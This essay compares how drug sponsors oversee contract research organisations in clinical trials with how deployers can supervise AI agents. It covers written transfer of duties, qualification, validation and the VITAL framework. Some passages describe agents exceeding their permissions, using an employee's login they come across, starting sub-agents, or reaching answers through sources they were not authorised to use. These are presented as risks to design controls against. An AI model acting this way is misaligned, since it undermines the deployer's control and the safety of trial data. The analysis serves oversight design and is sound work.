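# What the oversight of outsourced clinical trials teaches about supervising AI agents

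## Who does what in an outsourced trial and in an agent deployment

A clinical trial tests a drug on people to learn its benefits and harms. Before a company can sell a new drug, it must submit trial results to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Most drug companies hire contractors for some of this work, such as finding hospitals, collecting data, checking records and writing reports, but regulators still hold the drug company responsible for the whole trial. Over about thirty years, regulators and industry have developed detailed rules and practices for this arrangement.

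Companies are now entering a similar arrangement with AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Someone gives the agent a goal, the agent does the work, and the company then has to check whether it was done properly. To judge whether the methods of trial oversight would help, we first have to match the parties in a trial to those in an agent deployment. This takes some care because a trial has many more parties than the two that sign the outsourcing contract.

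### One trial, from protocol to drug application

Suppose a small company wants to test its drug for high blood pressure on 600 patients in 40 hospitals. Good Clinical Practice (GCP), the international standard for running trials, defines the roles in such a trial. The current text is *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical rules.

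The company is the sponsor, which takes responsibility for starting, managing and funding the trial. Its first job is the protocol, the document that sets out the trial's objectives, design, statistics and organisation. Here the protocol would state which patients may enter, what dose they take, how the trial randomly assigns them to the drug or a placebo, and how staff measure blood pressure. At this stage the sponsor should also identify which data and processes are critical to the trial. In this trial the blood pressure readings would be among the most critical.

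The company has no staff near most of the hospitals, so it hires a contract research organization (CRO). ICH now classes CROs as service providers, a wider category that includes any person or organization supplying a service for trial work, such as a laboratory. The sponsor and the CRO sign an agreement before the work starts. The sponsor may hand over any or all of its activities, but it keeps ultimate responsibility for them. In this example, the CRO manages the hospitals and the data, and the sponsor handles medical questions and deals with regulators.

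Two outside bodies see the plan before any patient enrolls. The regulator receives an application, and an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) reviews the protocol, the consent forms, the recruitment advertisements, any payments to participants and the investigators' qualifications. ICH recommends a committee of at least five people, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one with no tie to the hospital. Only members independent of both the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The committee can refuse the trial or demand changes. It also reviews the trial periodically while it runs and can suspend or withdraw its approval.

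Each site has an investigator, usually a doctor at the hospital, who leads the team that works with patients. The team obtains consent, admits only eligible patients, gives out the drug, keeps the original records and reports the data to the sponsor. The sponsor chooses and pays the sites, but investigators have their own duties under GCP, above all towards the participants at their site. They can delegate tasks to nurses or pharmacists but remain responsible for those tasks.

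Monitors check the trial while it is running. In an outsourced trial they often work for the CRO, and they must not take part in the clinical work at the sites they check. At one of the 40 hospitals, a monitor might confirm that every patient consented before entering, compare a sample of the reported blood pressures with the patients' charts, look at how the pharmacy stores the drug, and see whether staff reported adverse events on time. Other monitors work remotely and examine the accumulated data from all the sites, often with statistics. Important findings go to the sponsor, which decides what to do about them and must also have somebody check the CRO.

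The sponsor can add further layers of oversight. An auditor who is independent of the trial and its routine monitoring examines whether the processes for running the trial are adequate. A data monitoring committee of independent experts can periodically review the safety and efficacy results and advise the sponsor to continue, change or stop the trial.

After the last patient finishes the trial, statisticians analyse the data and the sponsor, or the CRO on its behalf, writes the trial report. The report has to disclose important quality problems and what the sponsor did about them. It then goes into the application to approve the drug. The regulator reviews the application, can send inspectors to the hospitals, the sponsor and the CRO, and then decides whether the sponsor may sell the drug.

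### How much of the work sponsors hand over

IQVIA, a CRO with about 93,000 employees, estimates in its 2025 annual report to the US securities regulator (*Form 10-K*) that the drug industry spent about $159 billion on clinical development that year, and that about $75 billion of it, or 47%, went to outside firms. IQVIA sells these services, and it warns investors that market data of this kind "are inherently imprecise", so the share is best treated as roughly half.

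The share of trials in which a CRO plays any part can be far higher. *Validation of the Ontario Protocol Assessment Level (OPAL) Tool*, an Italian study, covered 513 trials, of which 462 (90%) involved a CRO. Industry sponsored 92% of the trials in that sample and almost half were cancer trials, so the figure does not represent trials that universities start on their own. Seven members of ACRO, the CROs' trade association, worked on 7,634 studies with 1.4 million participants in 2025, according to its *State of the Industry Report*.

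Half the money and nine-tenths of the trials are consistent figures if most sponsors hire a CRO for part of the work and keep the rest. *Resourcing and Outsourcing Trends in Drug Development* (Barnes, 2025) describes roughly this arrangement, based on the views of 25 people who manage outsourcing or influence decisions about it. They described a move away from handing a whole trial to one CRO. Sponsors tended to keep programme leadership, regulatory strategy, statistics and medical oversight in house or with consultants they trusted, and to send out project management, data management, record keeping and medical writing. Several also complained about staff turnover at CROs, and small companies in particular suspected that the experienced team at the sales meeting would soon move on to a richer client. Barnes collected perceptions and no performance data, but the complaint reflects a real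 feature of the contractor's role, which is that the people doing the work change even though the sponsor's contract is still with the same firm.

### The guideline and its revisions

ICH adopted the first version of the guideline, E6, on 1 May 1996, so that regulators in its member regions could accept each other's trial data. The revision of November 2016, E6(R2), kept the old text and made about two dozen additions, including a new section on managing quality according to risk. The third revision, E6(R3), is a rewrite. It has a set of principles, an Annex 1 that applies them to clinical trials in general, and an Annex 2 for less traditional designs, such as trials that take place partly in patients' homes or use data from routine care. ICH adopted the principles and Annex 1 on 6 January 2025, and they took effect in the European Union on 23 July 2025, according to EMA's *ICH E6 Good clinical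 practice*. The FDA (2025) announced them as final guidance in the United States on 9 September 2025, though FDA guidance is not legally binding, as Bieze notes in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)* (2025). ICH adopted Annex 2 on 3 June 2026 and merged it with the rest into one document on 16 June. It takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. The American version of Annex 2 still appears to be a draft, the FDA's *E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice* (2024), labelled "Not for implementation".

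### What an AI agent is

Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), from the drug company AstraZeneca, IQVIA, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Irvine, define an agentic system in *VITAL* as AI software that pursues human-set objectives by planning, retrieving information, using tools, coordinating tasks and interacting with users or other systems. They wrote the definition for trial work, so it suits this comparison. With a simple chatbot, a person decides whether to act on the answer, but an agent can act itself, for example by querying a database, placing an order or passing a task to another agent. The full sequence of steps an agent takes in one task is its trajectory.

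Burugupalli and colleagues work through the example of choosing hospitals for a trial. One component reads the protocol and extracts what the trial needs. Another looks up how fast each hospital enrolled patients in the past. Both may work correctly, but the hand-off between them may omit each hospital's current capacity. The final ranking then looks sensible but misleads the people who use it. Someone who sees only the ranking is unlikely to catch the mistake, because it lies in the trajectory (the steps that led to the ranking).

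The developer builds the AI model that an agent runs on, and the deployer puts the agent to work. They can be the same company but often are not.

One deployment as of late 2026 is at the Nanjing factory of the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes a warehouse there with more than 100,000 storage locations, where shuttle vehicles, lifts and cranes move materials. More than 80 agents run the operation, and together they decide which box goes to which point on the production line, and when. At night one agent reads the next day's production orders, identifies the materials that the lines will need most and has the machines move them closer before the morning shift. A ZTE vice president told Xinhua that the distance travelled to collect materials had fallen from more than 400,000 metres a month to about 160,000,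 but this is the company's own before-and-after figure, with no comparison site. ZTE also reports that its supply chain operations at the factory use more than 9 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. No human staff could read that much text, so whoever checks these agents has to work from samples, summaries or software.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

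In ZTE's warehouse, the more obvious analogy is that the agent is the contractor, because ZTE hands work to agents much as a sponsor hands work to a CRO. But agents often come through another firm. *Kyndryl will run AI agents inside Toyota Finance's live IT operations* (Dina, October 2026) reported that the IT services company Kyndryl, together with Toyota Systems, would put agents into Toyota Finance's live computer systems. The companies disclosed no timeline or results. Here the natural contractor is Kyndryl, and the agents are its tools or staff.

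| Seat in a trial | The agent is the contractor | The supplying firm is the contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The deployer | The client that hires the firm |
| CRO | The agent | The firm, with the agent as its tool or staff |
| Investigator | Empty, unless the deployer makes a named professional answerable for the results | Empty, unless the client or the firm does so |
| Monitor | The deployer's staff, or software they set to watch the agent | The firm's staff watch the agent; the client's staff watch the firm |
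| Auditor | A person at the deployer, or from outside, with no part in the work, if the deployer appoints one | An auditor whom the client sends, if the contract allows it |
| Ethics committee | Empty | Empty |
| Regulator | Largely empty | Largely empty for the agent; the client's own industry regulator may ask questions |

The last two rows differ little between the columns. In general, no independent committee has to agree before an agent starts work, and no authority approves agents as products the way the FDA approves drugs. The people affected by an agent's actions usually have not signed a consent form either.

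It is harder to say who fills the investigator's role in an agent deployment. *Scotiabank launches agentic AI tool to give bankers more client time* (Kervin, 2026) reports that the Canadian bank has introduced two agents. The bank says a financial analysis that used to take an hour now takes less than a minute, and credit reviews are up to 30% faster. If the bank makes the individual banker answerable for each review, that banker is something like an investigator, close to the case and with a duty of their own. But no one fills that role if the banker merely passes the result along.

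The developer's role depends on whether the contractor is taken to be the agent or the firm that supplies it. If the agent is the contractor, the developer has no direct counterpart in a trial; the nearest would be the university that trained the CRO's staff. If the supplying firm is the contractor, the developer is either that firm or its subcontractor, and GCP already calls for sponsors to oversee work that a service provider subcontracts.

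GCP's vocabulary fits the second reading more literally. ICH defines a service provider as "a person or organisation" and puts software under a separate heading, computerised systems. A sponsor assesses whether a service provider is suitable and then oversees it. Somebody has to validate a computerised system, which means establishing and documenting that it consistently meets its specified requirements. CROs already use AI in trials, though not all of it takes the form of agents. ACRO reports that 71% of its members use AI in choosing and opening sites and 57% in monitoring them. A sponsor that hires one of these firms has an ordinary contractor that uses AI as one of its tools.

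The readings can also be true at the same time, at different levels. Toyota Finance has to supervise Kyndryl, which has to supervise its agents. Toyota Finance can put its demands in a contract, and Kyndryl can lose money or customers if it doesn't meet them. Kyndryl has no such contract with an agent. It has only the instructions and permissions it gives the agent and whatever checks it runs on the agent's work.

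## Transferring duties in writing

A sponsor that hires a CRO has to settle which of its legal duties the CRO takes over. In the United States, two short paragraphs in section 312.52 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations govern this. They are part of the federal rules on testing new drugs in people, which the government keeps current online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987). The text in force on 16 June 2026 has the same wording as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer of obligations to a contract research organization* (2001).

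### The American rule, clause by clause

Under the first paragraph, a sponsor may transfer "responsibility for any or all of the obligations" that the drug-testing rules place on it. These include choosing qualified investigators and monitors, giving investigators the information they need, ensuring proper monitoring, reviewing safety evidence as it arrives, and promptly warning FDA and the investigators of significant new risks. A few obligations are exact. For example, a sponsor that concludes its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk must stop the trials that present the risk within five working days.

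The sponsor must describe any transfer in writing. The document must describe each obligation transferred, unless the sponsor transfers all of them, in which case a general statement saying so is enough. Any obligation the document does not cover "shall be deemed not to have been transferred", so it stays with the sponsor.

Suppose the sponsor of the blood pressure trial in 40 hospitals transfers the choice of investigators and the monitoring of sites to the CRO, but neither firm thinks to mention sending investigators new safety findings. Six months in, patients start to faint, and each firm assumes the other is warning the hospitals. Under the default, the sponsor has failed in its duty. Blaming the sponsor seems sensible, since it had all the duties to begin with and could have compared them with the document before signing. The default also means that every duty has an owner, even if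 the document is badly drafted. If the sponsor had signed a general statement transferring everything, the CRO would have been in breach instead.

Under the second paragraph, a CRO that takes on an obligation must follow the regulations that apply to that obligation, and FDA can take the same action against it as against a sponsor. For the obligations it has taken on, every mention of "sponsor" in the drug-testing rules also covers the CRO.

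The rules on medical devices have no such paragraph. They do not define CROs or give them any responsibilities. *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations* (2021), FDA's manual for inspecting both, says the agency therefore holds the device's sponsor responsible when a CRO breaks the rules in a device trial.

The regulator also learns of the transfer. As issued in 1987, FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* required the sponsor to name the CRO in its application to start testing and to list the obligations transferred, or state that it had transferred them all. Before the first patient enrolled, FDA could therefore know whom to ask about each obligation.

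A list of obligations can still be vague, because some of the obligations are vague themselves. FDA acknowledges in its manual that the regulations are not specific about how sponsors should monitor a trial, so a CRO that takes on "monitoring" has considerable latitude in how to do it. Sponsors and CROs define such duties more precisely in further documents, such as statements of work and quality agreements. FDA's inspectors ask for every version of these documents when the outsourced service is critical to the trial.

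### What the international guideline adds

Section 3.6 of the ICH guideline covers the same subject, with more attention to timing. The sponsor should document its agreements before the work begins and update them when the transferred activities change significantly. An agreement can be a contract or a set of documents. The CRO agrees in it, where applicable, to follow the protocol, GCP and the law, to record and report data using the agreed procedures, to keep the essential records for the required period, and to allow monitoring, audits and inspections.

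Under ICH, as under the American rule, the sponsor keeps any activity that is not "specifically transferred to and assumed by" a service provider. Because the activity must be "assumed", listing it is not enough, and the provider must also take it on. Unlike the American rule, Section 3.6 has no provision for a general statement that all duties have been transferred.

If a trial has several sponsors and their agreement does not assign a responsibility, all of them have it. If the sponsor finds a contractor to do part of an investigator's job, such as a nursing firm that measures blood pressure in patients' homes, the investigator remains responsible for that work.

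The sponsor should also oversee important activities that the CRO subcontracts. The CRO should manage the quality of its own work and report incidents that might affect participants' safety or the trial's results. The American rule has no clause on subcontractors. It defines a CRO as a person that takes on a sponsor's obligations "as an independent contractor with the sponsor", and a firm whose only contract is with the CRO does not clearly fit that definition. On that wording, the CRO would remain responsible for any duty it subcontracted.

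### Who is responsible after a transfer

The two texts seem to conflict over who stays responsible. The American rule lets a sponsor transfer "responsibility" for its obligations, while the guideline lets it transfer only activities and leaves it with the "ultimate responsibility". If a sponsor signs a general statement transferring everything, the American rule, read literally, leaves it with no obligations under the drug-testing rules, but under the guideline it is still responsible for the whole trial. FDA has published the guideline, but only as guidance, which cannot overrule a regulation.

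In practice FDA holds both firms responsible. Ann Meeker O'Connell, then an acting associate director at the agency, confirmed in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* that unlisted duties stay with the sponsor. She added that sponsors "retain the ultimate responsibility" for the quality and integrity of the data they submit. Under the inspection manual, inspectors check whether the written agreements define each side's tasks. They also ask who approves the final decision on each outsourced activity, how often the two firms met, whose procedures they followed, and whether the sponsor really oversaw the CRO.

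The agency acted on this view in 2009, when it sent a warning letter to the drug company Johnson & Johnson and, three months later, another to the CRO ICON (Kenneth Getz, Tufts University, *Ominous Clouds Over Outsourcing*, Applied Clinical Trials, 2010). The second letter concerned two antibiotic studies that ICON had run for Johnson & Johnson. CenterWatch (2010) called it the first time the FDA had cited a CRO for duties that a sponsor had delegated.

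Lawyers who advise the industry read the position the same way. FDAnews' *Sponsors' Delegation Won't Transfer Liability to CROs* draws on the expertise of Elaine Tseng of the law firm King & Spalding. Paula Katz, a lawyer who used to work in FDA's compliance office, made a similar point at a 2022 meeting, as reported in *Sponsors need to maintain robust oversight of CROs to avoid FDA enforcement* (Eglovitch, 2022).

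One way to reconcile the texts is to distinguish two meanings of "responsibility". The CRO is responsible for carrying out the duty it took on, and the sponsor is responsible for the data it submits to the regulator. This is an interpretation of FDA's practice that section 312.52 doesn't state explicitly, so a sponsor that had transferred all its duties could still dispute its responsibility for the data in court.

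It is harder to establish whether written transfers prevent failures. Meeker O'Connell named "a lack of clarity in the transfer of obligations" as a source of trouble for sponsors. Getz reports that FDA raised a different worry at a conference, that sponsors transfer responsibilities and then forget about them. Even a perfect list of transferred duties would not prevent that. Getz also cites studies from his own centre at Tufts in which heavy use of CROs was associated with faster trials of comparable quality, measured for example by errors per data form. But those studies cover outsourced work in general and don't isolate the effect of the written transfer.

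### A transfer list for an agent that handles data queries

A data query is a question to a hospital about an entry that looks wrong. Say a site reports a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers) of 14. Someone asks the site to check, a nurse finds 140 in the patient's chart, and the site corrects the entry. ICH makes the investigator responsible for the accuracy of what the site reports, and corrections should be traceable and not obscure the original entry. Handling queries is repetitive and leaves a written record, so an agent could plausibly do it. In the blood pressure trial the CRO manages the data, so it would be the agent's deployer.

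In *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, Holmström (2026) offers a template for the document the CRO would need. His "delegation contract" is an internal record, not a legal agreement. It names an accountable manager and sets out what the agent may and must not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, and who can withdraw its authority. It also places the agent in one of three tiers. In the lowest tier, the agent only drafts or recommends, and a person acts. In the middle tier, it takes narrowly defined actions once certain checks pass. In the highest, it completes a class of routine cases without prior approval.

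Holmström's worked example is a billing agent in the middle tier. The agent may send a standard reply about an invoice's status but may not waive a fee or close a complaint from a customer in hardship. He uses the example to illustrate his argument and reports no test of the contract inside a company.

The list below uses several of his fields and adds entries, suggested by the trial rules, for sub-agents and for what each firm retains. The details are invented.

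| Entry | Terms |
|---|---|
| Owner | The CRO's lead data manager for the trial, by name |
| Agent | The model, instructions and tools, each with its version number |
| Duties | Check new blood pressure readings, visit dates and doses against preset limits. Send a query when an entry is missing, impossible or out of order. Send one reminder after seven days. Close the query when the site has answered and the entry passes the check. |
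| Permitted tools | Read access to coded patient data, without treatment assignments. Write access to the query log only. Messages to site staff through the trial's data system. |
| Prohibited actions | Enter, change or delete trial data. Suggest the value it expects. Contact patients. Open the randomization system. Close any query that touches on a possible side effect, a patient's eligibility or consent. |
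| Sub-agents | One, which translates queries. It sees only the text of the query and may not start further agents. |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the model, instructions, tools or protocol change |
| Retained by the CRO | Every data management duty not listed above, including a weekly review of a sample of closed queries, control of the agent's access, and incident reports to the sponsor |
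| Retained by the sponsor | Every duty it did not transfer to the CRO, oversight of the CRO and its subcontractors, and ultimate responsibility for the data |

The agent is banned from suggesting a value in its query because a busy nurse might simply accept it, which would put the agent's guess into the trial's data.

Three replies from a hospital show how the list would work. If a nurse corrects 14 to 140 and gives a reason, the agent checks the new value and closes the query. If the nurse asks whether to measure the patient again, the list has no entry for the question, so it stays with the CRO and the agent should pass it to the data manager. In the third case, the agent has queried a reading of 82, and the nurse replies that the figure is right and that the patient "felt odd on the stairs afterwards". The confirmation is a reason to close the query, but the remark may describe a side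 effect of the drug, in which case the agent must leave the query open. The agent can apply the list correctly only if it recognizes that the remark may describe a side effect.

A list of prohibited actions has no counterpart in section 312.52. It is useful for agents, even if strictly redundant when anything unlisted stays with the deployer by default, because an agent may have the technical means to take unlisted actions and its instructions may make a related action look helpful. Listing the most likely and most harmful of these also gives the CRO specific actions to block in its software.

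### Delegation that software can check

The transfer list is written for people, but several research groups want to put part of it into a form that other computer systems can check. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi et al., 2026) proposes digital credentials for agents that tie each agent's actions to a responsible human for a limited time.

Their scheme builds on verifiable credentials, which are claims with a cryptographic signature that exposes tampering. An issuer signs the claim, the holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it before granting access. In the trial, the CRO's data manager might sign a credential allowing this agent to read coded data and write to the query log until 31 March. The trial database would check the signature, permission and date, and reject any request that failed a check.

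Ramil and colleagues designed this scheme to counter several abuses. An agent may exceed its authority, which in their threat model includes using a permission nobody gave it, overspending its budget or continuing after its time is up. A human owner may later deny responsibility for what the agent did. Someone may also secretly swap the model behind an agent. The scheme guards against swaps by combining a fingerprint of the declared model with checks on how the agent behaves over time. They also prove a theorem about enforcing time limits, under explicit cryptographic and system assumptions.

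If the model behind an agent changes, the list may describe something that no longer exists, even though the agent keeps its name and login. The change resembles the staff turnover that sponsors complain about at CROs, except that the CRO is still there to answer for the work. Ending the authority at once, as the example does, is stricter than ICH's advice to update agreements when activities change significantly, but a supplier can easily update the software, and an update may alter how the agent handles every query.

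The credential and the list both include the owner, the permitted tools and the expiry date, all of which software can check. The rule against suggesting a value would be hard for software to check, because a leading question is still an ordinary message sent through a permitted channel.

Permissions also differ from duties in a more basic way. The database refuses any action that a credential does not cover, but a duty missing from a list still has to be done. Suppose nobody has listed the job of making sure that the hospitals answer their open queries before the statisticians begin. Since no one will make a request, no system will refuse one, and the analysis may go ahead on uncorrected data. The retained-duties default assigns that job to the CRO, whereas a credential alone would leave it unassigned.

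A CRO also might not need such an elaborate scheme. Ramil and colleagues assume an open network where strangers' agents deal with one another without a trusted intermediary. In a trial, the sponsor and the CRO know each other and control the systems. An account with narrow rights, an expiry date and a named owner would give them much of the benefit.

### What changes when the contractor is an agent

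The default on unlisted duties would also work well for AI agents. It takes one sentence and covers even duties that the drafters never thought of. Section 312.52 does not apply outside drug trials, so a client and its supplier would have to put the sentence into their own contract. Where two firms run agents together, as Kyndryl and Toyota Systems plan to do for Toyota Finance, it would also be useful to copy the guideline's rule for joint sponsors, which would make each firm responsible for any duty their agreement failed to assign.

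Under the other half of the American rule, a CRO takes on a duty and FDA can act against the CRO if it fails. This has no equivalent for an agent. In both texts, the party that receives the duty is a person or an organization. An agent can perform the task, but it has no licence, money or legal standing to lose, so it cannot take on the duty in ICH's sense of "assumed". The duty must therefore stay with the last person or firm in the chain. If a bank hires a firm that uses agents, the bank can transfer a duty to the firm in writing, and the firm can then give its agents tasks but no duties. If the bank runs the agent itself, it is in the position of a device sponsor, who answers for everything the contractor does.

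A CRO that wants to subcontract has to find a firm and sign a contract, which gives the sponsor time to ask questions. An agent may be able to start a sub-agent in the middle of a task, and Ramil and colleagues note that software agents can be copied and run at machine speed. Oversight that relies on paperwork to identify each sub-agent will lag behind. It is safer to decide in advance which sub-agents may exist, give them no more access than the parent agent has, and end their authority when the parent's ends. A task that the parent fails to pass on should return to the deployer, not the parent, because the parent never held a duty.

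Open-ended instructions are harder to fix. Holmström considers "help with customer support" too broad and would prefer a duty such as drafting replies to billing inquiries from approved articles. That helps, but the nurse's remark about the stairs would be hard to handle even under a narrow list. CROs also work under vague duties, such as "proper monitoring". They fill the gaps with trained staff, written procedures, GCP and calls to the sponsor, and they have a reason to be careful because they are accountable for the result.

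An agent may fill some gaps well and others badly, and it is difficult to tell in advance which. Holmström draws on a field experiment with management consultants, in which the language model GPT-4 raised speed and quality on some tasks but made answers less accurate on another. Current models make fewer such errors, but his argument still holds because it concerns what a manager can infer from an agent's record. Success at one step of a job is weak evidence about the next step, even when the two look alike. A good record on impossible blood pressures would therefore be a poor reason to let the data-query agent judge remarks about side effects.

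Finally, the list may not match what the agent can reach. Holmström describes how this can happen without anyone deciding it. An agent drafts messages in the same window where an employee can send them, somebody adds a one-click option to save time, and drafting has turned into sending. Credentials cover only part of the gap. Ramil and colleagues exclude weaknesses inside a company's own network, such as stolen employee passwords, from their threat model. An agent that came across an employee's login could use it without showing its own credential to anyone.

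Human contractors run into the same mismatch. *Sponsor Oversight*, by the consultancy GxP-CC, describes a case that inspectors presented at a joint symposium of the FDA and the British medicines regulator. The case involved a placebo-controlled trial in a progressively debilitating disease. Under the protocol, the independent evaluators who assessed the patients were not to know who was getting the drug. But they had access to electronic systems with laboratory results and heart monitoring that could have revealed it. The CRO's monitors were responsible for granting and removing that access. The inspectors faulted the procedures for controlling access and detecting misuse, and found that the failure had affected the reliability of the data.

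The protocol in that trial stated clearly what the evaluators should not know, but the access settings contradicted it. Before the data-query agent starts work, the CRO could check for such contradictions. Someone would log in with the agent's account and try each prohibited action on a copy of the database: change a reading, open the randomization system, and start a second sub-agent. If an attempt succeeds, that prohibition depends entirely on the agent's compliance.

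## Checking that a contractor or an agent is fit for the work

A transfer list is of little use if the party receiving the work cannot do it, so a sponsor has to check that a CRO is suitable before hiring it. The industry calls this check qualification. Trial software goes through a different check, called validation. The data-query agent would do a contractor's job but is also software, so it is not obvious which check should apply.

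### How a sponsor qualifies a CRO

Section 3.6 of the ICH guideline makes the sponsor responsible for assessing service providers and choosing ones that can adequately do the work. The sponsor should have access to the information it needs for this, such as the provider's standard operating procedures (its written instructions for routine tasks) and performance metrics. The provider may rely on its existing quality system, even one not designed for GCP, as long as the system is fit for purpose in the trial. For example, a courier that carries blood samples might already have strict temperature controls for shipping vaccines. The sponsor can accept those controls once it has checked that they would keep the samples cold enough.

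The guideline leaves the method to the sponsor. UCSF's *ICH-GCP E6(R3) Service Provider Changes*, a handout from the University of California, San Francisco, advises sponsors to look at how a provider controls changes, manages problems, protects the integrity of data and trains its staff. Sponsors often do this through a qualification audit. For the blood pressure trial, an audit of the CRO might go like this:

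1. The sponsor lists the work it plans to transfer and marks the parts where a mistake could harm patients or spoil the results, such as the handling of blood pressure readings.
2. It asks the CRO for documents: procedures, training records for the proposed team, a list of subcontractors and software, and figures such as how long data queries stayed open in earlier trials.
3. Auditors visit the CRO, in person or by video. They interview the people who would do the work and ask them to demonstrate it, for example by raising and closing a query.
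4. The auditors check whether practice matches the documents. They might pick ten corrected entries from a finished trial and trace each one back to the query, the hospital's reply and the person who made the change. They might also ask who tested the last software update before the CRO installed it.
5. They report what they found, and the CRO replies with a cause, a remedy and a date for each problem.
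6. The sponsor approves the CRO, rejects it or attaches conditions, records why, and sets a date for the next audit.

Most of the evidence from such an audit is indirect. The trial has not started, so the auditors have to judge the CRO by its procedures, its people and its work for other clients. The samples are also small. If 5% of the CRO's data corrections were faulty, a random sample of ten would contain no faulty ones about 60% of the time. Sponsors can accept these limits partly because a firm usually changes slowly. Staff leave, as the outsourcing managers in Barnes's study complained, but their replacements should get the same training and follow the same procedures.

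### Contractor or computerised system

Suppose the CRO has passed its audit and now wants the agent to take over its data queries. ICH reserves the role of service provider for people and organisations, so the CRO keeps that role and the agent counts as a computerised system. ICH already provides for software that acts on the data, since one clause says that every correction should carry the name of "the person or computerised system making the correction".

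Several parties can be responsible for such software. Bregnhøj, a Danish regulator who helped draft the third revision, explains the division in the slide deck *Data Governance*. The sponsor is responsible for systems it puts in place, and investigators are responsible for systems they deploy specifically for a trial. The sponsor should also review whether a hospital's ordinary record systems are good enough for the trial. ICH adds that the responsible party must ensure that systems somebody else developed are validated. A CRO that builds its agent on another company's model therefore cannot leave validation to that company.

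In practice, the sponsor would use both checks. When qualifying the CRO, it would ask how the CRO validated the agent.

Two other documents are relevant, but neither resolves the question. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), issued jointly with FDA on 14 January, describes AI as "system-level technologies" that generate or analyse evidence about drugs. Under that description too, an agent counts as software. The first four of the ten principles are human-centric design, a risk-based approach, adherence to relevant standards and a clear context of use, according to Stephenson Harwood's *FDA and EMA jointly issue guiding principles of good AI practice*. Bleifer (2026) points out in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are not formal guidance. More specific rules may follow, since EMA (2026) listed guidance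 on AI in clinical development as ongoing work in notes of a June meeting with industry.

The other document, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, is much more detailed but covers drug manufacturing, not trials. PIC/S is a cooperation scheme for medicines inspectorates, and the annex is a draft addition to the EU's manufacturing rules. It applies to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models, which most current agents run on, "should not be used" in applications with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. An equivalent rule for trials would probably bar the data-query agent from its job.

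That restriction may not be in the final text. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a consultant's column of 4 November 2026, reports that the draft drew about 1,300 comments and that EMA expected a final text by the end of the year. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* says the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI and large language models in manufacturing. EMA held the workshop on 30 June and 1 July to collect expert evidence, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* says the agency is reassessing its position.

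### What validation would require of the agent

ICH says the responsible party should validate a system by defining its requirements, testing the system against them and keeping the records. The depth of testing depends on what the system is for, how important its data are and how it could affect patients or results. The tests should cover the settings for the particular trial as well as the standard functions. Known faults can remain if somebody justifies leaving them and, where necessary, reduces the risk.

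Companies have traditionally validated computer systems with scripted tests. For example, a tester enters a systolic pressure of 14, and the system passes if it raises a query. As Burugupalli and colleagues explain, an agent may take different but equally acceptable steps each time, so exact repetition is often the wrong criterion. An agent may also reach a plausible answer by unacceptable steps, such as reading a source it had no authority to use. ICH's definition of validation can accommodate agents, because a specified requirement can be a rate. The CRO could, for example, require the agent to leave the query open in at least 99% of cases where the hospital's reply mentions a possible side effect.

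The manufacturing draft would help the CRO set that figure, even though it doesn't cover this model. PIC/S says a new model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the CRO would first have to measure how often its human data managers miss such remarks. Without that baseline, it couldn't tell whether 99% was better or worse than its current process. An expert in the process should set the criteria before the test starts. The test should use cases the developers haven't seen, covering rare variations and every relevant subgroup, which for this agent might mean each language and each type of query. When the model's confidence is very low, returning "undecided" may be better than guessing.

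The draft also lets a company test the model less if a person makes the final decision using the model's output, but the company must then monitor that person's performance as it would for any other manual process. Sachin Bhandari, a columnist for Pharmaceutical Online, thinks monitoring the person is the harder part, because most teams know more about testing software than about showing that a person reviews consistently.

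### The VITAL framework

These rules barely address systems that plan and use tools. Burugupalli and colleagues developed the VITAL framework to try to fill that gap for drug development. They reviewed 113 sources, 72 of them peer-reviewed, and compared seven groups of standards, including the three documents above. They also interviewed 18 specialists in drug development, trial operations and AI between January and March 2026. The existing standards were fairly strong on intended use, data governance and monitoring, but weaker on limiting an agent's autonomy, controlling its tools and reconstructing its steps afterwards. Similarly, 98 of the 113 sources dealt with model drift and continuous learning, but only 14 dealt with security and tool misuse, and only 5 with limits on autonomy and approval gates.

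The interviewees broadly agreed that neither checking outputs nor any single metric was enough, and that higher risks should require more evidence. They differed mainly in emphasis. Technical staff talked more about permissions and logs, while clinical and governance staff talked more about accountability and what they would need to see before signing off.

VITAL has four layers:

- Frame: the company writes down what the agent is for, which data it may use, which decisions it influences and what it must not do. It then scores the risk.
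- Establish: it puts eight kinds of control in place before testing. One is least-privilege access, which gives the agent no more access than the task needs.
- Validate: it tests five areas of behaviour, namely planning, tool use, retrieval of information, coordination between agents, and interaction with people.
- Document: it keeps ten categories of evidence, in an amount that depends on the risk, so that a later reviewer can see why it approved the agent.

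Human review also needs to be tested. Burugupalli and colleagues count a reviewer as an effective control only if they have enough information, authority and time to prevent the harm. A reviewer who sees only the final ranking of hospitals, for example, lacks the information to notice a faulty hand-off.

The risk score starts from a ladder with ten levels.

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
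|---|---|---|
| A1 | Retrieves information | Searches the protocol |
| A2 | Summarises | Extracts the schedule of visits |
| A3 | Points out patterns | Shows that a protocol has many procedures |
| A4 | Applies fixed rules | Scores feasibility against set thresholds |
| A5 | Recommends | Ranks possible outcome measures |
| A6 | Recommends in context | Ranks hospitals by staffing, start-up time and competing trials |
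| A7 | Carries out pre-approved actions | Sends follow-up messages to hospitals |
| A8 | Plans and acts towards a goal | Works through open monitoring findings until they are closed |
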